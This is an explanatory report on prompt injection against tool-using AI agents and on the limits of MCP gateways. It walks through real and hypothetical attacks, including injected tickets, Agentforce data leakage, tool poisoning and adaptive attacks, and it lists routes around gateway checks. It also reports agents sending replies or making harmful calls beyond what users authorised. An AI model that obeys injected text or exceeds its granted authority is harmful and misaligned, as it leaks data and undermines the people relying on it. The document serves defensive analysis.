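# MCP gateways and prompt injection: what filtering, access rules and logs can and cannot do

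## Prompt injection, tool-using agents and MCP gateways

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI system that reads and writes text. The attacker hides an instruction in material the model should only process, such as an email it has been asked to summarise, and the model follows it. Companies use MCP gateways as one defence. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard through which AI applications and tools communicate, and a gateway is a server between the two that can inspect, block and record the traffic. It does not change the model, which can still follow an injected instruction, so its value depends on how many attacks it keeps from reaching the model and how much it limits the damage from those that succeed.

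### Agents and tool calls

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a program that lets a model choose actions and then carries them out. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance lists external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows as the components around the model. Designers intend agents to work without continuous human intervention.

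An agent acts through tool calls. A tool is ordinary software, such as a database search or a function that sends email. The agent's program gives the model a list of tools, with a short description of each and the inputs it needs. To use one, the model writes a structured request containing the tool's name and the inputs. The program, not the model, runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes another request or its answer. One question from a user can lead to many such rounds.

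After a few tool calls, the model's prompt (all the text it is working from) contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the tools returned. If the tools fetched web pages or opened emails, strangers wrote part of that prompt.

### How a document can steer an agent

Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, an older attack in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Developers fixed SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the user's input separate from the command so that the database can never treat the input as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models offer no such separation. A model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, and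 nothing in that process marks which text is instruction and which is data. Training can teach a model to favour its developer's instructions, but the underlying technology still doesn't distinguish instructions from data, and David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

His example is a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in a CV for the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so. The candidate has no account on the system and never uses it directly.

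That is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants the instruction in content that the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a tool result. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types it into the agent's input. Heaton (2026) describes a direct case in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* Inti De Ceukelaire, a researcher at the security company Intigriti, earned more than $50,000 in bug bounties by testing customer-service chatbots. Some of them offered to email a transcript of the conversation, and De Ceukelaire got them to send what amounted to phishing emails to other people from the addresses of the companies using the chatbots.

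The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), an early paper on indirect prompt injection, classified the possible attacks and demonstrated several on real systems, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. It argued that once an application retrieves arbitrary text and can call other software, an attacker can reach its users remotely. Indirect injection is the kind most relevant to gateways because the planted text often arrives in tool results, which gateways carry.

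### The confused deputy

Long before language models, security engineers had a name for this kind of problem, the "confused deputy", which is a privileged program that someone tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the term with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code for the machine, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also updated the system's billing file, which ordinary users had no permission to change.

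One user named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write to that file. It was, so the debugging output overwrote the bills. The lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* explain that the compiler could write to the user's directory on the user's authority and to the billing file under a separate permission. The access check worked as designed, but it did not depend on whose request the compiler was carrying out.

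An agent with access to company systems is in the compiler's position, but the problem is worse. The compiler went wrong over a single input, a file name, which a programmer can write code to check, whereas an agent can go wrong over any sentence it reads. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He argues that engineers can repair the classical version of the problem, but with a language model they can only reduce its likelihood and impact. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he adds, it may be a bad place to use a language model. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors note that a hijacked agent acts under its own trusted identity, so the audit logs look legitimate and detection comes late.

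### MCP and the gateway

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced MCP in November 2024. By May 2026, MCP had become the de facto standard for connecting AI services, according to the US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). A July 2026 release post put monthly downloads of the main developer kits at close to half a billion (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

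Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes the protocol's three roles. The host is the application the user sees. It works with the model and keeps the full conversation. One or more clients run inside the host, and each connects to exactly one server. A server offers tools, such as access to a customer database or a mail system, and may run on the same machine or remotely. By design, a server should receive only the information it needs and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers.

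Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the sequence of messages, with a weather service as its example:

1. The client sends a request called `tools/list`. The server returns its tools, each with a name, a description and a schema, which is a formal statement of the inputs the tool accepts. Here the tool is `get_weather` and its input is a location.
2. The host shows this list to the model, and the model selects a tool.
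3. The client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and the input, "New York".
4. The server runs the tool and returns a result, in this case a line of text with the temperature and the conditions. The client passes it on to the model.

Whoever runs the server writes the description in step 1. The result in step 4 may contain text from anyone. Both enter the model's context.

The model can select and call tools by itself. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call. The NSA points out that authorisation in MCP is also optional and that many implementations leave out authentication entirely.

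An MCP gateway is a proxy server that relays messages between MCP clients and MCP servers and can apply rules to them. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a typical design, combines allow and deny lists for tools, rate limits, cleaning of suspicious text, human approval for sensitive calls and a scanner for tool descriptions. Its specification also requires an audit record of every decision. Other gateways focus more on connecting clients and servers. GitHub's draft *MCP Gateway Specification*, for example, is mainly about translating between kinds of connection, though it also covers authentication and keeping servers apart.

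The NSA describes MCP-aware security proxies as limited and still maturing. It says they may offer "partial mitigations" and advises caution where sensitive data is involved.

### A support agent with one bad ticket

The example from here on is a made-up company that sells a product to 40,000 customers and uses an agent to answer support tickets. Anyone can open a ticket through a public web form. The agent reads the ticket, looks up the customer's record, searches internal staff notes about past problems, and sends a reply. It reaches each of these systems through an MCP server.

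Whoever set the agent up was in a hurry and gave it one broad credential, meaning a single key that opens everything the support department uses. The gap between what the job needs and what the key allows is wide:

| Tool | What the job needs | What the broad credential allows |
|---|---|---|
| Customer lookup | The record of the person who wrote the ticket | All 40,000 records |
| Internal notes | Notes on similar problems | Every note, including private remarks about customers |
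| Email | A reply to the person who wrote the ticket | Any message to any address |
| Ticket system | Reading and updating the current ticket | Reading, changing and deleting every ticket |

A ticket arrives in which an ordinary complaint is followed by an injected instruction to collect other customers' records and email them to an outside address. The agent fetches the ticket as usual, and the text enters the model's prompt as a tool result. If the model follows the instruction, its next calls look up customers and then send an email. Each call is well formed and carries a valid credential. The customer database cannot distinguish these lookups from the agent's routine ones, just as Tymshare's operating system had no basis for stopping the compiler.

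In 2026, a similar attack worked on a real product, Agentforce, a line of AI agents that work inside Salesforce's customer-management software. Poireault (2026) describes the attack, by researchers at Zenity Labs, in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*. Companies that use Salesforce can put a form on their website where strangers leave their details as sales leads, and their entries go straight into the customer database. The researchers planted instructions in such a form. When an agent later processed the record during normal work, it queried account data, including company names and deal sizes, and leaked the data to the outside. The attacker needed no login, and no employee had to click on anything.

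Zenity reported the problem in June, and Salesforce fixed it on 18 August by repairing a safeguard that should have stopped data from leaving through links. An agent that reads strangers' text can still come across an injected instruction. The researchers warned that any agent has the same exposure if it reads outside submissions, displays links or images, and can query sensitive data.

Broad credentials are common, too. According to the NSA, users of the MCP server for GitHub, the code-hosting site, gave it blanket access to act for them, which let malicious or compromised tools read private code repositories and publish their contents in public ones.

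### Likelihood, damage and blast radius

The support company can lower its risk in two ways. It can make a successful injection less likely, for instance by filtering tickets before the model reads them. Or it can make a successful injection less harmful, by limiting what the agent can do afterwards. A simple formula keeps the two apart:

**expected loss = attempts × chance of success × damage per success**

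The first factor depends mostly on the attackers and is probably growing. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for these attacks. A gateway can reduce the other two factors. Description checks and content filters mainly lower the chance of success, while access rules and limits on where data may go mainly lower the damage.

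Some invented numbers show why the difference matters. Suppose the company receives 1,000 malicious tickets in a year and 1 in 100 succeeds. That makes ten successes, and if each exposes 40,000 records, the formula gives a loss of 400,000 records. The company only has 40,000. The multiplication assumes that damage adds up, and leaked data mostly doesn't, because the second thief gets the same records as the first. For a loss that can happen only once, the chance of at least one success is what counts. If the attempts are independent, that chance is

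1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance of success per attempt and n is the number of attempts. With p at 1% and n at 1,000, it comes to more than 99.99%. Now let the company buy a filter that is ten times better, so that p falls to 0.1%. The chance of at least one success is still 63%, and the expected loss drops from nearly all 40,000 records to about 25,300. Ten times fewer attacks succeed, and the company saves a little over a third of the loss.

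Suppose the company keeps the old filter and instead limits the agent to one customer record per ticket. Ten successful attacks then expose at most ten records. Filtering alone would match this only if p fell to about 1 in 4 million. The better filter is still useful, and more so with the limit in place, because it then cuts the loss by the full factor of ten, from ten records to one. The real odds are probably worse, because attackers learn from failed attempts, so the attempts are not independent.

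Limits can also stop an agent from doing useful work, such as answering tickets. Some jobs require the dangerous action itself, as when an agent pays refunds. In those cases the company can reduce the possible damage only so far, so the chance that an attack succeeds matters more.

An average can also hide a rare but severe incident. Security engineers therefore look at the blast radius, the most harm a hijacked agent could do with its access before someone stops it. David C suggests estimating it by imagining that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools and asking what the worst case would be. The right-hand column of the table shows the worst case for the support agent. The attacker could copy the entire customer list, write to any of those customers from the company's address, and delete tickets, including the one that carried the injection.

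The harm may also spread past the agent's own tools. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors describe a scenario in which an attacker gets into a support-ticket agent through a badly vetted scheduling component, then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

The definition also includes time. If the support agent looks up five records a second, copying all 40,000 takes a little over two hours, and a person who cuts it off after ten minutes limits the loss to 3,000 records. If the lookup tool accepts a single request for every record, nobody will be able to stop the copying in time.

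## How well models resist prompt injection today

David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete fix, because a language model, unlike a database, does not separate instructions from data. Researchers are training models to favour their developers' instructions, and working on detectors for injected text and ways to mark which part of a prompt is data. He regards all of these as attempts to add a distinction that the technology lacks, and he warns developers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites, and better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. He fears the same will happen as companies build language models into most of their applications.

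If he is right, nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore an injected instruction, but models may still differ in how often they follow one. A model with no internal boundary between instructions and data might fail once in three attempts or once in three million, and that difference would matter to a company deciding whether to let an agent read its support tickets.

### An impossibility argument

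Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that separating instructions from data would not be enough even if a model could do it. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. Whether the agent should pay depends on whether that claim is true. An agent that ignores everything in its emails will also refuse refunds that the department head has approved.

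Contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. These norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what authority it moves. An attacker can make a harmful action look proper by falsifying one of these details, such as the authority.

The formal version is short. When the agent decides, it has some evidence that it has verified and some claims that it has not. Take two situations in which both parts are identical. In the first, the approval is genuine and paying is right. In the second, an attacker invented the approval and paying is wrong. Since the agent has the same information both times, it pays with the same probability, p. Its chance of paying the attacker is p, its chance of refusing the honest claimant is 1 − p, and

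**p + (1 − p) = 1**

So at least one of the two errors has a probability of a half or more. If the agent always makes the same decision on the same information, one of them is certain.

Suppose the support company receives 1,000 tickets a year that request a refund by citing an approval the agent cannot check, and ten are fraudulent. An agent that always pays will pay all ten fraudulent claims, while one that never pays will turn away 990 honest customers. Paying half of them at random results, on average, in five fraudulent refunds and 495 wrongful refusals. A more intelligent model can't do better if it has no information that distinguishes the fraudulent tickets from the honest ones.

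The proof is correct, and it is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. The theorem does not establish that such a pair of situations exists in any given deployment. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say so themselves, explaining that it depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker controls and which norm applies. If the agent can check the approval in a finance system that the attacker cannot alter, or ask the department head, the two situations no longer look the same and the theorem no longer applies.

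Some harmful actions are also wrong in every situation. The malicious ticket in the running example contains an instruction to email other customers' records to an outside address. No legitimate ticket would require that, so the company can forbid it outright without losing any useful work. The theorem doesn't apply here because it covers only actions that would be right in some situation.

The theorem shows that an agent can't have perfect judgement if it must act alone on claims it can't check. For other agents the problem is difficult, which is a weaker conclusion than the paper's title suggests, though the title does say "may". Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue informally that attackers can invent an open-ended range of contexts, while each verification method covers only some of them. They expect unverifiable claims to become more common as agents gain autonomy. That prediction seems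 plausible, but it depends on how companies will use agents. A human clerk faces the same limit when someone emails to say that the boss has approved something, and employers respond with rules about which claims the clerk has to check.

### When the attacker can revise

The experiments in the same paper are more worrying than the theorem. The main one used an email assistant that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and could send email. The user asked only for something like a summary of recent messages. The attacker falsely claimed, in messages the assistant would read, that it had permission to reply, and the attack counted as a success if the assistant sent anything.

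The attack success rate (the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal as the test defines it) was 0.67% with messages written in advance. A second model then ran an adaptive attack, writing new messages and revising them after each failure, for up to 15 rounds in each of three separate runs per scenario. This attack succeeded in 96.7% of the 150 scenarios. The best messages also worked on other companies' models without further revision, in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

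Repeated attempts alone would not produce that result, since 45 independent attempts, each with a 0.67% chance, would give the attacker about a 26% chance of at least one success. Most of the difference came from messages written for this target, and the first such message already worked in 61.4% of cases.

The set-up favoured the attacker. The attacking model had a copy of the developer's instructions to the assistant. Those instructions told the assistant to take actions it judged appropriate without asking the user, which ruled out the simplest way of checking a claim. The harm was also mild, since an unwanted reply is much less serious than a stolen customer database. Even so, a model that looked almost immune to a fixed list of attacks looked almost defenceless on the same kind of task when the attacker could revise its attempts.

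Another test suggests that a model trained to resist injection can still exceed what the user authorised. SecAlign is a version of Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B trained to resist injected instructions. When the user had authorised only reading, SecAlign replied to 88.2% of emails containing a false claim of permission, compared with 54.0% for the ordinary model. The ordinary model also replied to 49.8% of similar emails without the claim, so much of the failure had little to do with deception. Both models were bad at keeping to what the user had asked for. Two classifiers built to detect injections were little better than chance at distinguishing emails with the false claim from those without it.

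In one test, clear limits from the user greatly reduced how often models overstepped their authority, which suggests that such failures are not inevitable. The test involved no attacker, only a colleague's email that combined a request the assistant had authority to carry out with one it did not. GPT-5.4 overstepped in 34% of scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added a sentence saying that messages to outsiders needed the user's approval, both rates fell to zero, and the older GPT-5.2's rate fell from 65% to 12%.

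### Eighteen models, one set of attacks

Some newer models do far better, at least against fixed attacks. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested 18 models in July 2026. Most of its scenarios used tool poisoning, in which the attacker plants the instruction in a tool's own description or other metadata. Each test connected an agent to two MCP servers, an honest one with tools for files and web requests and a malicious one with poisoned tools. The agent was then given a harmless task. The researchers had placed a file containing a fake secret where the agent could access it. A separate server stood in for the attacker's and recorded everything it received.

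The study tested each model on 45 scenarios through 12 frameworks, the software libraries developers use to connect models to tools, for a total of 9,720 combinations. After errors and unsupported combinations were excluded, 2,113 of the remaining 9,215 attacks succeeded, or 22.9%.

Earlier benchmarks of tool poisoning counted an attack as successful when the model wrote a harmful request, but this experiment actually ran the tools. In 12.1% of the successes the secret reached the recording server, and in another 23.0% the agent contacted that server without delivering the secret. The remaining 64.9%, or 1,371 cases, were mostly harmful calls that never reached the recording server. Of those calls, 1,067 went to a tool on the malicious server itself, which in the experiment only noted the call and returned a dummy answer. A real attacker's server would have kept whatever the call contained.

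The overall figure conceals a very wide spread. These are ten of the 18 models:

| Model | Successful attacks | Tests counted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 | 527 | 21.6% |
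| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 233 | 529 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

Between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5, the rate fell by a factor of more than seven. But newer models are not always safer. Mistral Large 3 did about twice as badly as Mistral Large 2. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely explanation is how much each developer invests in training its models to resist. They did not measure how well the models did their tasks when nobody was attacking, so a model's rate could also be low because it was poor at using tools.

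In four of Claude Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model's output labeled the planted text as a prompt injection, but the model still went on to make the harmful call.

The choice of framework mattered much less. Nine of the 12 configurations had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, including OpenAI's programming interface used without a framework. None of the 12 inspected tool descriptions for planted instructions, although the researchers' own simple scanner would have rejected some of the poisoned ones. The other three configurations differed because of incidental design features. Pydantic AI, at 16.6%, does not allow two tools with the same name, which happened to block several scenarios. AG2, at 4.6%, rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks required. The worst, smolagents at 34.4%, presents tools to the model as program code. Pooling all the models hides some variation.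 Among the nine similar configurations, the success rate against Llama 4 Maverick differed by as much as 36.5 percentage points, so a developer who has already chosen a model may still benefit from comparing frameworks.

Claude Fable 5's 0.4% comes from only two successful attacks in 465 tests. Even if all the tests had been independent, that count would be consistent with a true rate from about 0.05% to 1.5%. Every model faced the same unrevised scenarios, all based on published techniques, so the study did not test adaptive attacks like the one on the email assistant. Shaikh and Montaruli also point out that a model may do well partly because its training included similar attacks. Each test was a single exchange, which leaves out attacks that build up over a long conversation.

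### What developers report

Developers publish their own results in system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Claude Opus 5 beat that result in July. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 2.6% for Mythos 5, 2.8% for Fable 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Differences of a few tenths of a point probably mean little. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, both in the latest version and in its predecessors.

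The Decoder also reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios where the agent was using a web browser. That is an excellent result, though 129 failures in a row would not be surprising at a true rate of 2%. (The usual 95% upper limit for zero successes in 129 independent trials is about 2.3%.)

Better memory for known attacks would not explain all of this progress. The system card for Fable 5 includes tests on coding agents in which attackers could adapt their attacks over 200 attempts per scenario. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) gives the success rate as 0.41%, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Compared with the 96.7% success rate against the email assistant, this suggests that resistance depends heavily on the model and the task. Newer Claude models may be more resistant, but an instruction to leak a password during a coding task is also easier to recognise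 as wrong than a polite request for a reply in an inbox.

The next version improved again on indirect injection, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of its system card. None of these figures describes Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so they may not hold after an upgrade.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon also appears to be hard to attack. The security company PromptArmor runs a benchmark of long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* describes it as the only known benchmark in which attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon have succeeded. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses, but if its claim is right, the model has a perfect score on every other known benchmark and is still vulnerable. OpenAI conceded in December 2025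 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

### From a small rate to many attempts

Take Fable 5's 0.4% at face value and suppose that an attacker makes 500 independent attempts. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.004)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Against the better model, the attacker has an even chance of succeeding after 173 attempts. Against Amazon Nova Pro, where each attempt succeeds 49.7% of the time, two attempts give a 75% chance. The attacker therefore needs roughly a hundred times as many attempts against the better model, which is a large gain if each attempt is expensive or risky. Attempts at the support company are neither, because a program can submit 500 tickets through the public web form in an afternoon.

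Repeating the same attack on the same model usually gives the same result, so the attempts are not independent. When Shaikh and Montaruli ran their whole set of tests twice, 93.5% of the combinations gave the same result both times. If attacks had succeeded independently at each model's average rate, the two runs would have agreed only about 70% of the time.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that one attack text in 250 always works on a certain model and the other 249 never do. The average success rate is 0.4%. An attacker who picks one text at random and sends it 500 times still has only a 0.4% chance of success, because every repeat has the same result. With 500 different texts, drawn at random from a very large supply, the chance is 87%, the same as with independent attempts. Once a text has worked, the attacker can send it to every company that uses the same model in the same way, and it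 will work every time. The calculation with independent attempts therefore overestimates the risk from an attacker who repeats one message and underestimates the risk from one who tries many and reuses those that work.

For similar reasons, a benchmark average is a poor estimate of the attack success rate a company will see in use. The average gives each scenario a fixed weight, but an attacker will choose whatever works. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, success rates ranged from zero to 51.9% across classes of attack. Most of the scenarios behind their 0.4% figure also assumed that the victim had installed a malicious MCP server, whereas the support company's main worry is a hostile ticket arriving through a legitimate server.

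The rate per ticket could just as well be far lower than any benchmark figure, because nearly all tickets are harmless and some attackers make little effort. The company could get a better estimate by having testers attack its own agent, with the agent's actual tools and instructions, and letting them revise their attempts. It would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model.

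## What an MCP gateway sees and what goes around it

Suppose the support company installs a gateway between its agent and the four MCP servers it uses. The company replaces the servers' addresses in the agent's settings with the gateway's address. Customer 20871 then opens a ticket about a double charge, and the agent needs that customer's record.

### One lookup, step by step

The gateway can start by checking each request's access token, a string that stands for the caller's identity and permissions. Körbächer (2026) explains in *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28* that servers must accept only tokens meant for them, which helps stop someone from using one server's token on another. The gateway can refuse a request if the token is missing, expired or meant for a different server. These checks also protect servers that have no authentication of their own, as long as nobody can reach them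 directly.

The client then requests the list of available tools. The gateway collects the servers' lists and can remove entries before passing them on, such as the tool that deletes tickets. It can also check or rewrite the descriptions. A model is unlikely to call a tool it has never read about, but a hidden tool still works, and an injected instruction could mention it by name. The gateway therefore also has to refuse calls to that tool.

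The model picks the lookup tool, and the client sends a call with the tool name `lookup_customer` and the argument 20871. The gateway can read both. It can check that the argument has the right form, change the argument, hold the call until a person approves it, or refuse the call under the company's access rules.

If the gateway allows the call, it forwards the call to the customer database's server. The server should reject the agent's token, which was issued for the gateway, so the gateway attaches its own credential. The gateway can now hold the broad key that used to be on the agent's machine. But every lookup now reaches the database under the gateway's name, so the company needs the gateway's records to find out which agent made it.

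The server returns the record through the gateway, which can remove fields the agent doesn't need (such as payment details), scan the text for injected instructions, or withhold the result. The ticket came through the gateway earlier, so the gateway could scan it too.

Finally, the client gives the result to the host, which adds it to the model's prompt. The gateway has no access to what happens next. If the model has followed an injected instruction in the ticket, the first sign at the gateway is another well-formed call to `lookup_customer` with a different number.

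### The revision of July 2026

The version of MCP released on 28 July 2026 made gateways easier to build. In the previous version, a client and server began with a handshake, and the server could assign a session ID that the client attached to later requests. Those requests relied on what was agreed in the handshake, so a company running several copies of a gateway or server had to share that information between them. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the new version removed both the handshake and sessions. Each request now includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy can handle it.

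Without sessions, a server that needs to connect several calls returns a handle, an identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. A gateway can read and log the handle. But the handle is also in the model's prompt, and Körbächer points out that a prompt injection can read and reuse it there. Servers should therefore check on every call that the caller is allowed to access what the handle refers to.

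Another change affects how servers ask for something partway through a call, such as a confirmation from the user. They used to send the client a request of their own. Now they return a result that lists what they need, and the client repeats the original call with the answers. A gateway can inspect these questions and record the answers along with the rest of the traffic.

The most useful change for access rules is that a gateway can now read a tool's name without parsing the body of the message. MCP messages to remote servers travel over HTTP, the web's protocol, which puts a few labelled fields called headers before the body. The tool's name used to appear only in the body. Cloudflare's *The next generation of MCP* explains that a gateway had to parse the body just to distinguish a tool call from a request for the tool list. The specification now requires two headers, so the lookup arrives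 with `Mcp-Method: tools/call` and `Mcp-Name: lookup_customer`. A server can also mark some arguments, such as a region or an account number, for the client to copy into further headers.

Körbächer gives an example of a rule this makes practical: at most ten database queries per customer organisation per minute, and none from test machines to a certain region. Enforcing it used to require decrypting each request and searching the body for the right argument, and in most cases Körbächer has seen, nobody wrote such rules. Ordinary web infrastructure can now enforce them by matching headers.

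Copying information from the body into headers creates a risk because the two copies may disagree. A gateway could approve a harmless tool named in the header while the server ran a different one named in the body. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) therefore requires servers to reject any request in which the two differ. Older versions of the protocol had no such rule, so a gateway that relies on headers should also check the protocol version. The specification recommends that it refuse requests that use older versions. Körbächer suggests, as an alternative, sending them to a gateway that reads the body.

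The MCP project's advice on headers is not entirely consistent. In its release announcement, the project wrote that gateways can "route and authorize on headers directly". But its design proposal for the headers forbids gateways and servers from treating the copied values as trusted input for security decisions, because a model or a malicious client may have influenced them.

The two statements are compatible if gateways use headers to refuse calls and never to grant access. A gateway can reliably block every call to the deletion tool this way, provided the server checks that the header matches the body. Allowing access to account 20871 because the header contains "20871" provides no protection, since the header only repeats the request. The proposal therefore requires a separate check of the user's permissions. In the support company's case, even that check would not stop a hijacked agent,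 because the agent's permissions cover all 40,000 customers.

### What a call leaves out

A lookup of customer 20871 for an honest ticket and a lookup of customer 20872 for an attacker have the same method and the same tool name. The bodies differ by one digit, and neither contains the reason for the call. This is what a gateway can learn about the lookup:

| Information | Where a gateway finds it |
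|---|---|
| That this is a tool call, and to which tool | Headers and body |
| The customer number | Body, and a header if the server has marked that argument |
| The caller's identity | Access token, in a header |
| The name of the client software | Body, as stated by the client |
| Which other calls belong to the same ticket | Body, if the host sends trace context |
| The text of the ticket | An earlier result, if the gateway carried it |
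| The developer's instructions, the user's request and the model's reasoning | Only in the host |

The last row follows from the Model Context Protocol's rule that the full conversation stays with the host. The rule protects users' privacy from servers, but it also means the gateway can't see the information that would best explain a call.

The company could add a "reason" field to each tool and require the model to fill it in. But a model following an injected instruction could write a plausible false reason, so the field would be more useful to an investigator than to the gateway.

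A gateway can recover some of the context by keeping a record of earlier traffic. It carried the ticket from customer 20871, so it could block lookups of other customers until the agent has finished with that ticket. To do so, it has to match each call to a ticket. Trace context, a set of identifiers that engineers use to follow one piece of work through several systems, can help. The July revision documents standard names for the fields that carry it. If the host uses one trace for everything it does on a ticket, the gateway can group the calls. But the fields are optional, and they are in the message body, so a gateway that reads only headers will miss them. The gateway also depends on the host to fill them in correctly.

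### Routes around the gateway

A gateway can check only what people send through it, and an agent often has other ways to receive text and to act:

- An MCP server can be a program on the same machine as the host. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) describes how the client starts such a server itself and exchanges messages with it through the operating system's input and output streams. There are no headers and there need be no network traffic, so a gateway elsewhere receives nothing. The company can have the client start a small relay program that passes the messages to the gateway, but anyone who can edit the client's settings can remove it.
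- A host may give the model a command line or a browser. A command can start a program that connects to a database directly. If the command line is itself an MCP tool, the gateway receives the text of the command but not a record of everything the command goes on to do. A browser likewise makes its own connections to websites.
- When a user attaches a file, the host puts its contents straight into the prompt. If an employee drags a customer's PDF into the conversation, an injected instruction in it reaches the model without passing the gateway.
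- Some model providers offer built-in tools, such as web search, that run on the provider's own computers. The search and its results never become MCP messages on the company's network.
- The host displays the final answer directly to the user. The answer may contain private data, and if it includes links or images, they can carry data to an outside address. The data in the Agentforce attack left through links.

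The contents of large files may soon bypass MCP gateways too. In November, Model Context Protocol (2026) presented a draft extension for file transfers, which it expected to finish before the end of the year. In its example, a user saves a 41-megabyte PDF to a folder. The client first sends the file's name, type and size in an ordinary tool call. The server replies with an upload address, and the client sends the contents there, outside the MCP messages. A gateway that scans tool calls for confidential text would therefore find only the description of the file.

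The server chooses the upload address, so a malicious server could direct the file to an attacker's computer. The user approves the transfer before the address is known, so the approval doesn't cover the destination. The draft recommends that hosts keep a list of permitted destinations, but its developers haven't decided whether to make that mandatory. The draft also includes an option to send the file through the gateway. Even without that option, the reply containing the address passes through the gateway, which could block addresses it doesn't recognise.

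Some security advice can send more traffic around the gateway. The NSA recommends a local MCP server for private data, to reduce the risk of leaks. But if the host starts that server directly, the gateway never receives the most sensitive calls. The company can avoid this by running the server on its own network and connecting to it through the gateway.

### Complete mediation

Security engineers use the term complete mediation for a system in which every route to a resource goes through an access check. If an agent can reach the customer database through a command line as well as through the gateway, it can bypass the gateway's rules.

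Changing the address in the agent's settings adds a route through the gateway but leaves the old one open, so it doesn't achieve complete mediation. The company can close the old route with network rules. It sets the database to accept connections only from the gateway and limits the agent's machine to connections with the gateway and the model provider. The NSA recommends a filtering proxy for outgoing connections, with a list of permitted addresses and methods. It also recommends regularly scanning the network for MCP servers that are unapproved, lack authentication or have open paths to the internet. The scans need repeating because servers may change the network ports they use.

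Controlling who holds the keys (credential custody) adds a second barrier. If only the gateway holds the database key, a program the agent starts from a command line may reach the database but can't log in. The barrier fails if someone leaves a copy of the key in a settings file, or if an employee's own login is available on the same machine. Keeping all the keys in one place also makes the gateway a more valuable target.

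Neither measure affects the attached PDF. Complete mediation concerns routes to a resource, such as the database, whereas the PDF is a route to the model. The company could have complete mediation for its database and still miss much of the injected text its agent reads. It would have to handle attachments, built-in search and links in answers through the host's settings or on the provider's side.

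### Checks that the host can skip

Checks in the host can use the conversation, which the gateway doesn't have, but Son (2026) argues in *Governed MCP* that they are not a real barrier. Many safety products are libraries that a developer adds to the agent's program. A library runs only when the program calls it, and has the same privileges as the rest of the program. Any code running in that program can therefore skip the check or overrule its result, even if the library has no bugs.

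How serious this is depends on what the agent can do. A model that can only choose from a list of tools can't edit the program that runs it. This is true of the support agent as long as it has only its four tools. A coding agent that writes and runs programs on its own machine may well be able to interfere with a check there. Putting the gateway on a separate computer avoids the problem, because the agent can't change the gateway's code. But the host can still connect to something other than the gateway, and only network rules or missing credentials will stop it.

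Son's solution is to put the gateway in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which ordinary programs cannot alter. Son built an experimental operating system, Anima OS, in which agents run in a sealed environment and every call they make that has side effects must pass through the gateway.

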